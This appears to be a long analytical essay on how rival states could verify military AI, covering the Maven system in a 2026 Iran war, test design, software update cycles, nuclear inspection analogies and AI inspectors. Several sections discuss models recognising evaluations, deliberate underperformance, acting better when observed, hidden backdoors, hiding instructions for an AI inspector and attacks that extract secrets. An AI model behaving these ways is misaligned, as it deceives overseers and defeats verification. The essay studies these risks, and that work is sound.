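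Russia has adapted too. Its guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). A trial of either side's weapons against the other's older equipment would have wrongly predicted their performance in combat.

### Maven in the Iran war

The 2026 war in Iran shows how an AI system can work quickly without deciding the outcome of a campaign. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

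American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their operations in Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) also cites an American general who said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces had met their military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to use the Strait of Hormuz. In July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that few targets remained on his list. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official,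 told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

Both accounts could be true, since an air force can destroy its targets without making the enemy give in. A test before the war could have measured how many targets Maven produced in an hour, but not how Iran would respond to losing them.

On the first day, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count, and other counts are slightly higher. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings. The part that AI played is still in dispute:

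- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.
- In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people who were working from outdated information.
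- An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
- Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to check old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.

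If CNN's sources are right, Maven could have passed a test of whether it warns users about old data, and the warning would still have made no difference. If the Los Angeles Times is right, a model could have been excellent at interpreting the data it received and still have lacked the most important fact. Maven used Anthropic's Claude, a commercial model whose public versions any rival can test. But a rival could not have learned from those tests whether American records on Minab were up to date.

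In 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander ordered an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men. A survivor said they were all farm workers on their way home, but the US military did not accept this. A recognition test would count the detection as correct, whoever was in the vehicle. Shabibi also studied American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in late 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. But the number of strikes in which the US military used Maven is secret, so the software's effect is hard to judge.

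### How armies use their weapons

Long before AI, analysts misjudged armies by their equipment. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces usually matters more than how many it has or how advanced they are. Since 1918, successful attackers have spread out, moved from cover to cover, and used artillery to pin the enemy down while infantry and tanks advanced together. Successful defenders have hidden, spread their positions over a deep area, and kept reserves behind them. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. They are hard to learn, and many armies never master them.

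In March 1918 the German army broke through the British lines with hardly any tanks. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with three armoured divisions, after a huge bombardment by heavy bombers, and could not break through a deep German defence. Biddle also studied a tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces destroyed an Iraqi armoured unit and lost almost nothing. Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which gave away their positions and offered little protection. He concluded from computer simulations of the battle that American technology produced such a one-sided result only because the Iraqis had made mistakes like this.

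If Biddle is right, the same AI model is more effective against some armies than others. A targeting model that scores 95% in tests would be highly effective against vehicles parked in the open, but much less useful against an army that hides well. To estimate the threat from the model, a rival therefore also has to assess honestly how well its own army hides.

Analysts wrongly forecast a quick Russian victory in Ukraine in 2022, and Debs notes that Vladimir Putin shared their confidence. Russia had the tanks and aircraft the analysts had counted, but its commanders sent long armoured columns towards Kyiv along a few roads, where they ran short of fuel and Ukrainian infantry ambushed them. Tests of the tanks' guns and armour would not have predicted the attack's failure.

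AI might make tests a better guide to combat performance if software takes over some planning and coordination. These are much of what Biddle means by using forces well, and they have depended on thousands of officers whom no rival could examine. A rival could test the software directly. Troops would still have to carry out the plans, though, and many Russian units could not carry out theirs in 2022.

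### Why a pass says more than a failure

A system that passes a test can do at least what the test required, but the two sides must agree on the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. A system that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, so a state that showed only its best attempt would make its system look much stronger than it was. A system that passes may still perform worse in war than in the test, because the enemy can degrade its performance.

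A failure is much harder to interpret than a success, because the owner may have wanted the system to fail, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

Suppose state B thinks there is a 50% chance that state A has an AI system capable of planning a large air campaign. A capable system would pass a hard test 90% of the time, and an incapable one 2% of the time. If B is sure that the system will perform as well as it can, a pass should raise B's estimate to 98% and a failure should lower it to 9%. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that a capable system would fail on purpose. A pass still raises the estimate to 95%, but a failure lowers it only to 40%.

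States have long hidden their military strength, as China did when it concealed its army in 1950, and an owner that made its AI system fail tests on purpose would be doing the same. AI systems that can recognize a test are a newer problem. AI developers publish a system card, which reports on abilities and risks, with each major model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Anthropic had described such signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

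These findings do not show that any model has hidden a military skill, because a model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can. But they do mean that testers can't assume a model will behave the same way outside a test. A system can also behave better in a test than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A military model might likewise ask for human approval in every observed trial but not in the field. Observed trials are therefore better evidence of a model's capabilities than of how it will behave in the field.

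Attested tests are therefore better for showing that a state's military AI is strong than for showing that it is weak. A low score will do little to reassure a frightened neighbour, who would expect the same score from a state hiding what its AI can do.

### Tougher tests

B could make a test harder to prepare for by choosing the task at the last minute. For instance, the two sides could agree on 20 kinds of landscape, and B could announce an hour before the trial which one A's drones must search. A good result would suggest that the drones could cope with all 20. A would reveal more than it would in a rehearsed display, because after several surprise tasks B would start to see where the drones did badly. Disguising a test as routine work might also expose a model that performs worse when it detects a test, but it would not expose deliberate underperformance by A, which would know that foreign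 officers were coming.

B would trust a test most if it wrote the test itself, but the test could then reveal B's own secrets. If B brought pictures of its camouflaged tanks, A could keep them and train its systems on them. If B asked A's planning system how to cut off a particular island, A would learn which island B was worried about. B could use invented countries and another state's vehicles instead, but it would then learn less about how A's systems would perform in a war between A and B.

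Joint exercises would test more than the model. If A's drone crews spent a week in the field with B's officers beside them, the officers would see how many drones failed to launch, how quickly crews replaced them and whether anyone passed on the scouts' reports. Recognition scores don't measure these things. But the officers would also learn A's radio procedures, its tactics and how fast its units could fight, all of which would help B in a war. A could hide some of this by sending a unit that does things differently from the rest of its army, but then B would learn less about the army.

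The most realistic trial would set A's drones against targets that B defends with its own jammers and decoys, but both sides would have reason to hold back their best capabilities. If A's drones hit 60% of the time against B's older jammers, B can adjust its estimate because it knows it has better ones at home. A can't make that adjustment and may become overconfident. The trial is still acceptable as a way to convince B of A's strength, since B is better informed. But it is dangerous if A takes the result as a forecast, because overestimating one's own chances can cause bargaining to fail.

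These trials are of little help to a state that wants to prove it is weak. A failure would be more convincing if B's own engineers had spent months trying to get the best performance out of A's model and failed. They would need the model weights or something close to them, so A would have to give B nearly everything it had to prove its weakness. B would still not know whether A had a better model elsewhere.

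A state in this position might do better to show B a weakness in something other than its model. If A has only 500 drones, it can't launch 10,000, however good its model is. B would still have to make sure that A had no hidden drones and no factory that could quickly build more, but those are physical things it could look for.

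## How long does a verified result stay true?

If an inspector counts 100 missile silos, the number should still be nearly right a year later, because silos take a long time to build and satellites can detect the construction. But a test of a targeting model applies to only one version of a file, so the result may be out of date the same day if the owner replaces that file.

Even for missiles, a count stays accurate longer than an assessment of how well they work. From June to September 2025, Ukraine shot down 67 of 179 Iskanders and similar ballistic missiles, but in the first 24 days of October it shot down only 14 of 78 Iskanders, according to *Iskander* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI. Some reports credited a software upgrade. RUSI found no firm evidence for that and thinks a steeper flight path or better decoys could also explain the drop. The summer may also have been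 unusually good for Ukraine, which had stopped only about 15% earlier in the year. Under any of these explanations, a perfect count of Russia's missiles would not have shown the change.

### What can change after the inspectors leave?

A hash of a model's weights shows whether anyone has altered them, but an owner can improve a system in several ways without touching the weights:

| Change after inspection | Example | Does the hash of the weights change? |
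|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Engineers train a new model from the beginning | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Engineers adjust the existing model with new examples | Yes, unless they keep the adjustments in a separate file |
| New tools and prompts | A planning model gets access to a map database | No |
| More computation at run time | The planner gets an hour for each plan instead of a minute | No |
| New data from the field | Crews send in pictures of the enemy's latest decoys | Only if engineers train the model on them |
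| Fleet-wide software update | The maker sends every drone a new version overnight | Only if the update includes new weights |

A hash of the whole system, including code, prompts and databases, would change whenever someone added a photograph to a database, so a verifier could not use it to tell trivial changes from important ones. It also would not reveal extra computation, because that can be added without changing any file.

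A model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. The two versions would look the same on a list of models in service, but their hashes would differ.

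### How much can a system gain without new weights?

Researchers call the instructions, tools and memory around a model its harness. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a model improves its own harness while its weights stay fixed. The model attempts a set of tasks, the system groups its failures into patterns, and the same model proposes small changes to the harness.

The gains depend on the task and on how good the original harness was. *SIA* (2026) raised one model's score on a legal test from 13.5% to 50% by changing only the harness, and to 70.1% by changing the weights as well. On a task that rewarded fast code, nearly all of the improvement came from new weights.

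A good harness leaves less room for improvement. On TerminalBench-2, which tests how well AI agents work at a computer's command line, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.7% with a human-built harness. *Meta-Harness* (2026) automatically found one that scored 76.4%, though it searched on the same tasks it used for the final score. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) searched with another strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and could not improve on the starting score of 70.8%.

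But strong models can do badly with an unsuitable harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tried three harnesses with each of five models, and the choice of harness changed one Claude Opus model's score by 28 percentage points. A state that wanted to look weak could therefore take a test with a crude harness and install a better one afterwards. Such changes are fast and reversible, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, so the state could put the crude harness back before the next inspection.

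Letting a model work longer can increase its capabilities even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cyber skill by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this from about two hours to about 14. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no point at which more computation stopped helping. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results may overstate what the models could do in a real attack.

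Extra computation helps more on some tasks than others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that using ten times as many tokens raised scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points, but the set had only 12 problems, so the estimate is very uncertain. On a medical test, using more than 600 times as many tokens raised scores by only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A logistics planning system that can test its plans in a simulation would probably benefit more than a drone that has one second to recognise a tank.

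### How fast do weapons change in Ukraine?

The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reports that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in service in 2022, three to four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. Other estimates are similar. Samuel Bendett, an American drone expert, put the cycle for drones and defences against them at two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A senior British air force officer told a conference that equipment facing the jamming in eastern Ukraine needs a new version every eight weeks (Breaking Defense).

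These are experts' estimates, not measurements, and much of the change they describe is in radios and cameras rather than AI. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians. In 2023, small Ukrainian attack drones mainly used radio frequencies of 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and the jammers along the front could not cover the whole range.

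A system's performance can also change when its owner has not altered it. In October 2025 Russian vehicles began to advance under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine then fitted many drones with thermal cameras, which CEPA credits with helping to cut Russia's gains from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four by the end of the year. An inspector who had tested the drones in clear September weather would have overestimated their performance in November, even if no file on board had changed.

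Armies that are not fighting a major war update more slowly, and CEPA puts the American cycle at three or four years. But in a January memorandum, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), ordered officials to arrange for the latest AI models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release.

### A simple model of decay

Suppose that material updates, meaning ones that noticeably change what a system can do, arrive at random every 14 days on average. The chance that the inspected version is still in use after *t* days is then e^(−*t*/14). After 30 days it is e^(−30/14), or about 12%. The answer depends heavily on the average interval:

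| Average time between material updates | Chance that the inspected version is still in use after 30 days | Days until that chance falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 1.5 |
| 35 days | 42% | 4 |
| 7 months | 87% | 22 |
| 3.5 years | 98% | 135 |

To be 90% sure that their findings described the current version, an inspector would have to return every day or two in the first case, but only about every four months in the last.

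Real updates don't arrive at random. An army that updates every 14 days will certainly have replaced the inspected version after 30 days. Updates also come faster in a crisis, when a rival most needs to know what it faces. An owner that wants to mislead inspectors can install a new version the day they leave, so the true chance that the inspected version is still in use could be close to zero from the start.

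The model also treats a fleet as a single machine. In practice, some units will get a new version weeks before others, so an inspector might find several versions in one brigade.

Most importantly, the model doesn't estimate how much an update changes performance. If state A is trying to look strong, an old score is still useful to state B as a rough minimum, because A's updates will usually be improvements. The system may perform below that minimum if B's own forces have since learned to evade it, but B would know about that. If A is trying to look weak, an old score is much less useful, since a single update could remove the weakness.

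### Why do nuclear inspectors have a clock?

Nuclear inspectors can time their visits according to how long a state would need to make a bomb. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, starts from a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which might be enough for one bomb. It then estimates how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. That takes 7 to 10 days if the material is already plutonium metal, but 3 to 12 months if it is low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power stations.

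The inspections do not fully match these times. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, noted that the agency aimed to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium within a month, by which time a state could already have made the bomb parts. The estimate of seven to ten days was realistic, since Cochran reckoned that the United States made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Cochran also argued that even a month was too short for diplomacy to stop a state from finishing its bomb.

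Still, the inspectors know what material the state has declared, what it would have to make, and roughly how long the work would take. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and the link between training and performance is poorly understood. AI also has no agreed threshold like 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a state has already trained a better model at a hidden site, it may only have to copy a file.

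The IAEA reaches its conclusions about each country roughly once a year (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in the year between the IAEA's conclusions. The newest models have since exceeded that trend.

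With a cap on large training runs, inspectors can come closest to calculating how long a verified result stays true. If a forbidden run would occupy all of a state's chips for 60 days, a check every 30 days would catch it before it finished. But if better algorithms shortened the run to 20 days, it could start and finish between checks. As in Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, faster arming requires closer monitoring. Daley points out that inspectors give no warning if they discover a run only after someone has copied the finished model. Extra computation at run time can also add new abilities without a training run for inspectors to find.

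### Can monitoring keep up?

Daley, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse all favour continuous checks. Under continuous attestation, each machine might sign an hourly statement of what it is running. B would quickly learn that A had installed a new version, and could treat the old test score as out of date. But B would need another test to find out whether the new version was better. If A updated every two weeks, B would need 26 tests a year, and each might reveal more of A's weaknesses.

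The signatures would also give B useful military intelligence. A sudden update to every drone in one region might mean that A was about to attack, or that B's newest jammer had worked. If B had discovered camouflage that fooled A's drones, an unchanged hash would show that A had not yet retrained the model to see through it.

A could protect itself by sending the signatures 30 days late, but by then it would probably have replaced the versions they described. Drones near the front might also give away their positions by transmitting signatures. A could check the drones' signatures only at the depot, but then B wouldn't know what the crews loaded later.

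A simpler approach is for each side to tell the other about its updates. States must send the IAEA a revised description of a nuclear site whenever they plan a change that matters for inspections. Krawec recommends that AI developers voluntarily declare model updates, and rates this as moderately feasible because developers already publish system cards.

Advance notice would harm an army more than it harms a company or a power station. The Vienna Document normally requires 42 days' notice of a large exercise. A new battlefield technology that stays useful for only 35 days would be obsolete before a 42-day notice period ended. Even seven days' notice would use up a fifth of its useful life and give the enemy a week to prepare.

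Letting A notify B up to a day after each update would not slow A down, but it would give B no warning. A would also want an exception for urgent patches. States have used a similar exception for snap exercises to avoid announcing large troop movements.

The two sides could instead restrict how updates reach the weapons. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that changes to the rules inside monitoring chips should need approval from several authorised parties. If states applied the same requirement to weapons software, a rival could veto the repair of a flaw it planned to exploit, so no army is likely to accept this arrangement.

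A milder restriction would remove the radio link for updates and make technicians update each drone by hand, through a port that inspectors had sealed. If each drone took five minutes, 10,000 drones would take about 830 hours, or just over five days for 20 technicians working eight hours a day. Broken seals would show B that A had opened the ports. But an enemy who knew of a flaw could keep exploiting it in drones that had not yet been updated.

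Armies have good reason to fear outside control over a whole fleet. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, though the institute did not expect it to end the attacks. A treaty body that could block updates would have similar power.

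Verifying chips and launchers would interfere least with software updates, and the results would last longer. A count of chips can show the limits of what a rival could do, even when its software changes every week. Suppose A's chips can process 25 billion tokens a day. A could give 10,000 cyber agents 2.5 million tokens each, or give 500 agents 50 million each. B couldn't tell which A had chosen, but it would know that A would need about 20 times as many chips to give 10,000 agents 50 million tokens each.

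Better algorithms would gradually raise that limit, so B would have to revise its estimate even if A bought no more chips. Krawec also thinks a requirement to list all the hardware in data centers is unlikely soon, because it would need an international body with the power to demand the lists. The main military drawback for A would be that B could use an accurate list of chips and launchers to choose targets, and the list would stay accurate for longer than a test score.

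## Could rivals build an AI inspector that both trust?

Suppose state A says that its cyber unit only defends A's own networks. State B wants to check, but A won't let B's officers read the unit's code, because they would learn how A detects intruders. The two states could agree on an AI system to read the code instead. The system would run in a sealed room and output either "offensive" or "not offensive", and the two sides would then erase the system.

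No fixed calculation can settle that question. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model answered 870 questions correctly, because the two sides can write down the correct answers in advance, but nobody has a formula that separates offensive code from defensive code. Both attackers and defenders scan networks for flaws, and both keep working exploits, which defenders use to test their own systems. An inspector would have to consider whether the exploits work on equipment that A doesn't own, whether the programs hide from the owner of the machine, and whether the engineers mention B's power stations in their notes. An AI inspector could also help verify capabilities, for example by reading A's trial reports and placing A's targeting system in one of five broad bands.

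### Yes-or-no boxes for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads. An inspector who can't examine a bomb can't be sure that it isn't a replica, but no nuclear power wants to reveal how it builds its bombs. According to New Atlas, this is why most arms control agreements have concentrated on the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads.

Engineers tried to get around this with information barriers, closed boxes that show the inspector only a green or red light. The host must know that nothing else gets out, and the inspector must know that the light is accurate. These demands conflict, because the more tightly the host seals the box, the less the inspector can check inside it.

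From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such boxes in the Trilateral Initiative. The boxes would have checked whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. If the agreed amount was 2 kilograms and the container held 4, the inspector would learn only that it held more than 2. Engineers built prototypes, but the IAEA never used them in a real inspection.

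Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state and the British playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the weapon. They also designed a simple information barrier together, which showed that a state without nuclear weapons could help build the equipment without learning weapon secrets. They did not find a complete way for inspectors to confirm that the equipment in front of them matched the design.

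Lyu, Lyu and colleagues object in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025) that information barriers require both sides to trust complicated electronics that could contain a back door.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof whose detectors need no electronics. It requires a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector fires neutrons at the template and at the warhead under test. An array of bubble detectors stands behind each one. These are tubes in which passing neutrons leave bubbles that people can count.

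Suppose a genuine warhead should add 300 bubbles to a certain detector. The host secretly puts 700 bubbles in it beforehand, so that the total will be 1,000, and prepares every other detector to reach the same total. Apart from random variation, the inspector sees 1,000 bubbles in every detector, which reveals nothing about the warhead's design. If a fake added only 200 bubbles to the first detector, the inspector would see about 900 there.

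A host with a fake warhead could try to prepare one set of detectors to match it, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the warhead under test. A cheating host would guess right half the time, and would go undetected through five rounds only one time in 32.

Researchers at Princeton later used the method to tell apart arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes. A group at MIT tested a related photon-based method on mock warheads. Neither experiment involved a real weapon. Lyu and colleagues also argue that the inspector can't be sure the template is genuine, and the host can't be sure it won't give away secrets. The template is also useful only for checking warheads of the same design.

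### The Chinese warhead inspector

Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing propose replacing the template with a neural network. A plastic screen ten centimetres thick stands between the warhead and the detectors. It has a 20-by-20 grid of holes, and plastic rods fill 60% of them. The rods deflect neutrons, so the pattern reaching the detectors no longer shows the warhead's shape. In simulations without the screen, the readings clearly showed a ball.

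An inspection would work like this:

1. The host declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors build computer models based on the declaration while the host supervises.
2. Both sides simulate how neutrons would pass through many genuine and fake warheads, and train the network on the results.
3. They seal the trained program together.
4. They prepare numbered rods and detectors, and check a random selection.
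5. The host arranges the rods in a random pattern that it keeps secret.
6. The inspectors switch on the neutron source and enter the bubble counts into the program, which outputs 1 for a genuine warhead or 0 for a fake.
7. They repeat the test with new patterns.

Lyu and colleagues explain the repeated rounds with a standard story about a ring-shaped cave with a locked door at the back. Someone who claims to know the password walks in by either path, and the verifier then calls out which path to return by. A person who doesn't know the password can obey only half the time, so the chance of passing 16 rounds is one in 65,536.

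The warhead test may be weaker than the cave test, because the host chooses the pattern of rods, whereas the verifier in the cave makes an unpredictable demand in every round. The rounds may not be independent either, since a fake that exploits a weakness in the network could pass every time. More rounds might also help an inspector spy, because averaging the counts from many random patterns might cancel out much of the screen's effect and reveal the warhead's outline. Lyu and colleagues don't calculate either risk.

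Their evidence comes entirely from simulations. They started from a simplified warhead design published in 1990 and made fakes by roughly halving the uranium's enrichment or removing a third of the uranium. The simulated readings for the fakes look clearly different, but Lyu and colleagues don't say how often the trained network was right, or whether it would detect the removal of a much smaller amount.

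*China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a South China Morning Post article carried by The Star, mentions "millions" of simulated components and "extremely high accuracy", but neither claim is in the paper. The article also describes three hurdles: training and testing the network, convincing China's military leaders that it won't leak secrets, and persuading other countries to use it. The article says the project has cleared only the first.

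The network is also meant to accept loose uranium of the right quantity and enrichment as a genuine warhead. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the network doesn't depend on secret details of the design. But under a treaty requiring states to dismantle warheads, a host could present lumps of uranium and keep the real weapons.

The most useful precedent for an AI inspector that reads code is the joint work done before the program is sealed. But the two sides would find it much harder to agree on the training examples, because they can't use a simulation to settle whether a hacking tool counts as offensive. With uranium, both sides can accept simulated examples as correct because physics determines how many neutrons a given piece should produce.

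### A model as the trusted third party

People who don't trust each other often give their secrets to a neutral person, such as an auditor. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI model could take over this role. The paper calls the arrangement a "trusted capable model environment" and sets three requirements for it.

The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. The system must allow only agreed inputs in and only agreed outputs out, and both sides must be able to verify this. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

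One of their examples resembles the case of the two states. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, but the company doesn't want to reveal its code. They agree on a model, the exact wording of the question, and two permitted answers, yes and no. The model then reads the code and answers. In a stricter version, engineers would build the model into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, and put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Cutting the power would erase the chip's memory.

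Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, say existing technology meets all three requirements only in part. They also assume somebody has already checked the model for back doors, and that check is the hardest part for two hostile states.

In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, had to check whether a colouring of a network gave neighbouring points different colours. An ordinary program does this easily, but the model was right only 35% of the time. It was better at writing a program to do the check. Newer models are far more capable, but an AI inspector should still leave exact calculations to ordinary software and use its own judgement only where there is no formula.

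In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working version with small language models on an Nvidia H100 in its secure mode. They let the models answer in free text, then attacked them with questions designed to extract secrets. Without extra defences, between 49% and 100% of the attacks worked despite the secure hardware, because the models included the secrets in their answers.

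Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions. They also added a second model, from a different maker, to check each answer and rewrite any that revealed something about the secret. With these changes, at most 4% of the same kind of attacks succeeded. They also made the models produce the same amount of text every time, because a longer answer takes more time, which could reveal something about the secret.

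These defences protect only secrets that the owner has listed. If an answer reveals an unlisted secret, the second model doesn't check for it and the test doesn't count it as a leak, so the true leak rate may be higher. A military would have to list everything it wanted to hide, and the list would be one of its most sensitive documents. Even a 4% leak rate would be too high if an enemy could ask hundreds of questions. Rivals would therefore be safer with a few fixed verdicts than with written reports.

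### Making the inspector forget

Telling an AI system to forget a secret doesn't reliably work. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) tested an assistant that was supposed to have lost one record. When the researchers only told it not to use the record, it disclosed the deleted answer in 54 of 96 cases. When they rebuilt its memory without the record, it still disclosed the answer in 13, perhaps because it inferred the answer from the remaining text or already knew it from training.

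In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), simply asking an AI agent what it had been told to forget revealed the secret at least 87% of the time. Deleting the memory that users can see may not be enough either, since *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that some commercial agents had stored details about users that did not appear in that memory.

All three studies tested assistants designed to remember things. An inspector could have fixed weights and no long-term memory, and the host could shred the memory chips afterwards. But then the two sides would have nothing to examine if they disputed the verdict. They could keep a cryptographic commitment to the code and repeat the inspection later, as long as A still had the original files.

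### Who checks the inspector?

Before B accepts a verdict, it will want to know that A hasn't tampered with the model. Every check, though, relies on another tool that A might have tampered with. B could check the weights, but those came from training data and training code. A compiler translated that code into instructions for a chip, and an older compiler produced that compiler. The factory that made the chips used other chips to design and test them.

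Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described part of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A doctored compiler can insert a flaw into a program whose source code is clean. It can also doctor the next compiler it builds, even if that compiler's source code is clean too. Thompson concluded that people can't establish trust by reading source code alone, and ultimately have to trust whoever made their tools.

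Neural networks are harder still to check, because their behaviour isn't written in code that people can read. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can hide a flaw that only a secret signal activates. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no practical amount of testing will find it. For some simple kinds of network, even full access to the weights and training data doesn't reveal the flaw.

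The result means that B can't rely on tests alone. If the inspector judges 300 practice cases correctly, B can be 95% confident that it makes mistakes on less than 1% of similar cases, but B still won't know what happens when A puts the secret signal in one of its files. The result doesn't show that anyone has hidden such a flaw in a large language model, or that a flaw there would stay hidden under a close study of the weights.

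A could also try to fool an inspector that nobody had tampered with, for example by hiding instructions for it in the code it reads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats AI as usable for verification only if the systems are competent, trustworthy and robust against adversaries.

### Could the two sides build it together?

The most promising approach is for both states to train the same model separately. They would agree on public data, training code and random starting numbers, run the training on their own chips, and compare hashes of the finished weights. If the hashes matched, neither side could have secretly altered the weights. A doctored compiler on one side would also cause a mismatch, unless the other side's compiler had the same flaw.

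The states would have to agree on the random numbers used in training as carefully as on the data, because in one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest trainer uses honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Each state could therefore contribute half of these numbers, after committing to its choice. The two sides would also have to make their chips round results identically throughout training, and pay for the training twice.

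Joint training doesn't make the data safe. A large model learns from far more text than people can read, and either state could have planted misleading pages on the internet years earlier. State A would also have its own copy of the inspector, so it could keep rewriting its offensive code until the inspector cleared it. Shumailov and colleagues give this kind of private testing as a reason an open model may not be the best choice.

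Random selection would make rehearsal harder. The two states could train ten versions of the inspector and pick one at random after A had committed to its code, so A would have to fool all ten to be sure of passing. But versions trained on the same data are likely to share weaknesses.

Random selection can also protect against doctored machines. If A supplied ten machines and had doctored one, B would have only a one in ten chance of choosing it for the inspection, and could take the other nine apart. But B could never examine the machine used for the inspection, because it would have held A's secrets. And random selection wouldn't help if A had doctored all ten in a way B couldn't detect.

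The states could instead use two different inspectors, one from each side, and require both to clear A. Suppose each misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags an innocent state 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of violations will get past both, but an innocent A will fail 19% of the time. If they share half of their misses because they were trained on much the same text, about 5% of violations will get through.

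The bigger problem is that neither state wants its inspector to be neutral. State A could build one that always cleared A, and state B could build one that always accused A. If A's inspector always cleared A, the two together would catch no more violations than B's alone. Each state would therefore want to test the other's inspector on cases with known answers, which would expose a crude bias but not a hidden flaw.

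Limiting the inspector to a yes or a no mostly protects the host, A. Twelve monthly answers could, in principle, carry enough information to pick out one item from a list of 4,096. But if A is innocent, it knows that the correct answer is always "not offensive". A doctored inspector could send B a secret only by sometimes giving the wrong answer, and A would notice. The limit doesn't help B, because a one-word verdict can still be false and gives B less evidence to check than a full report would.

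### Where the regress can stop

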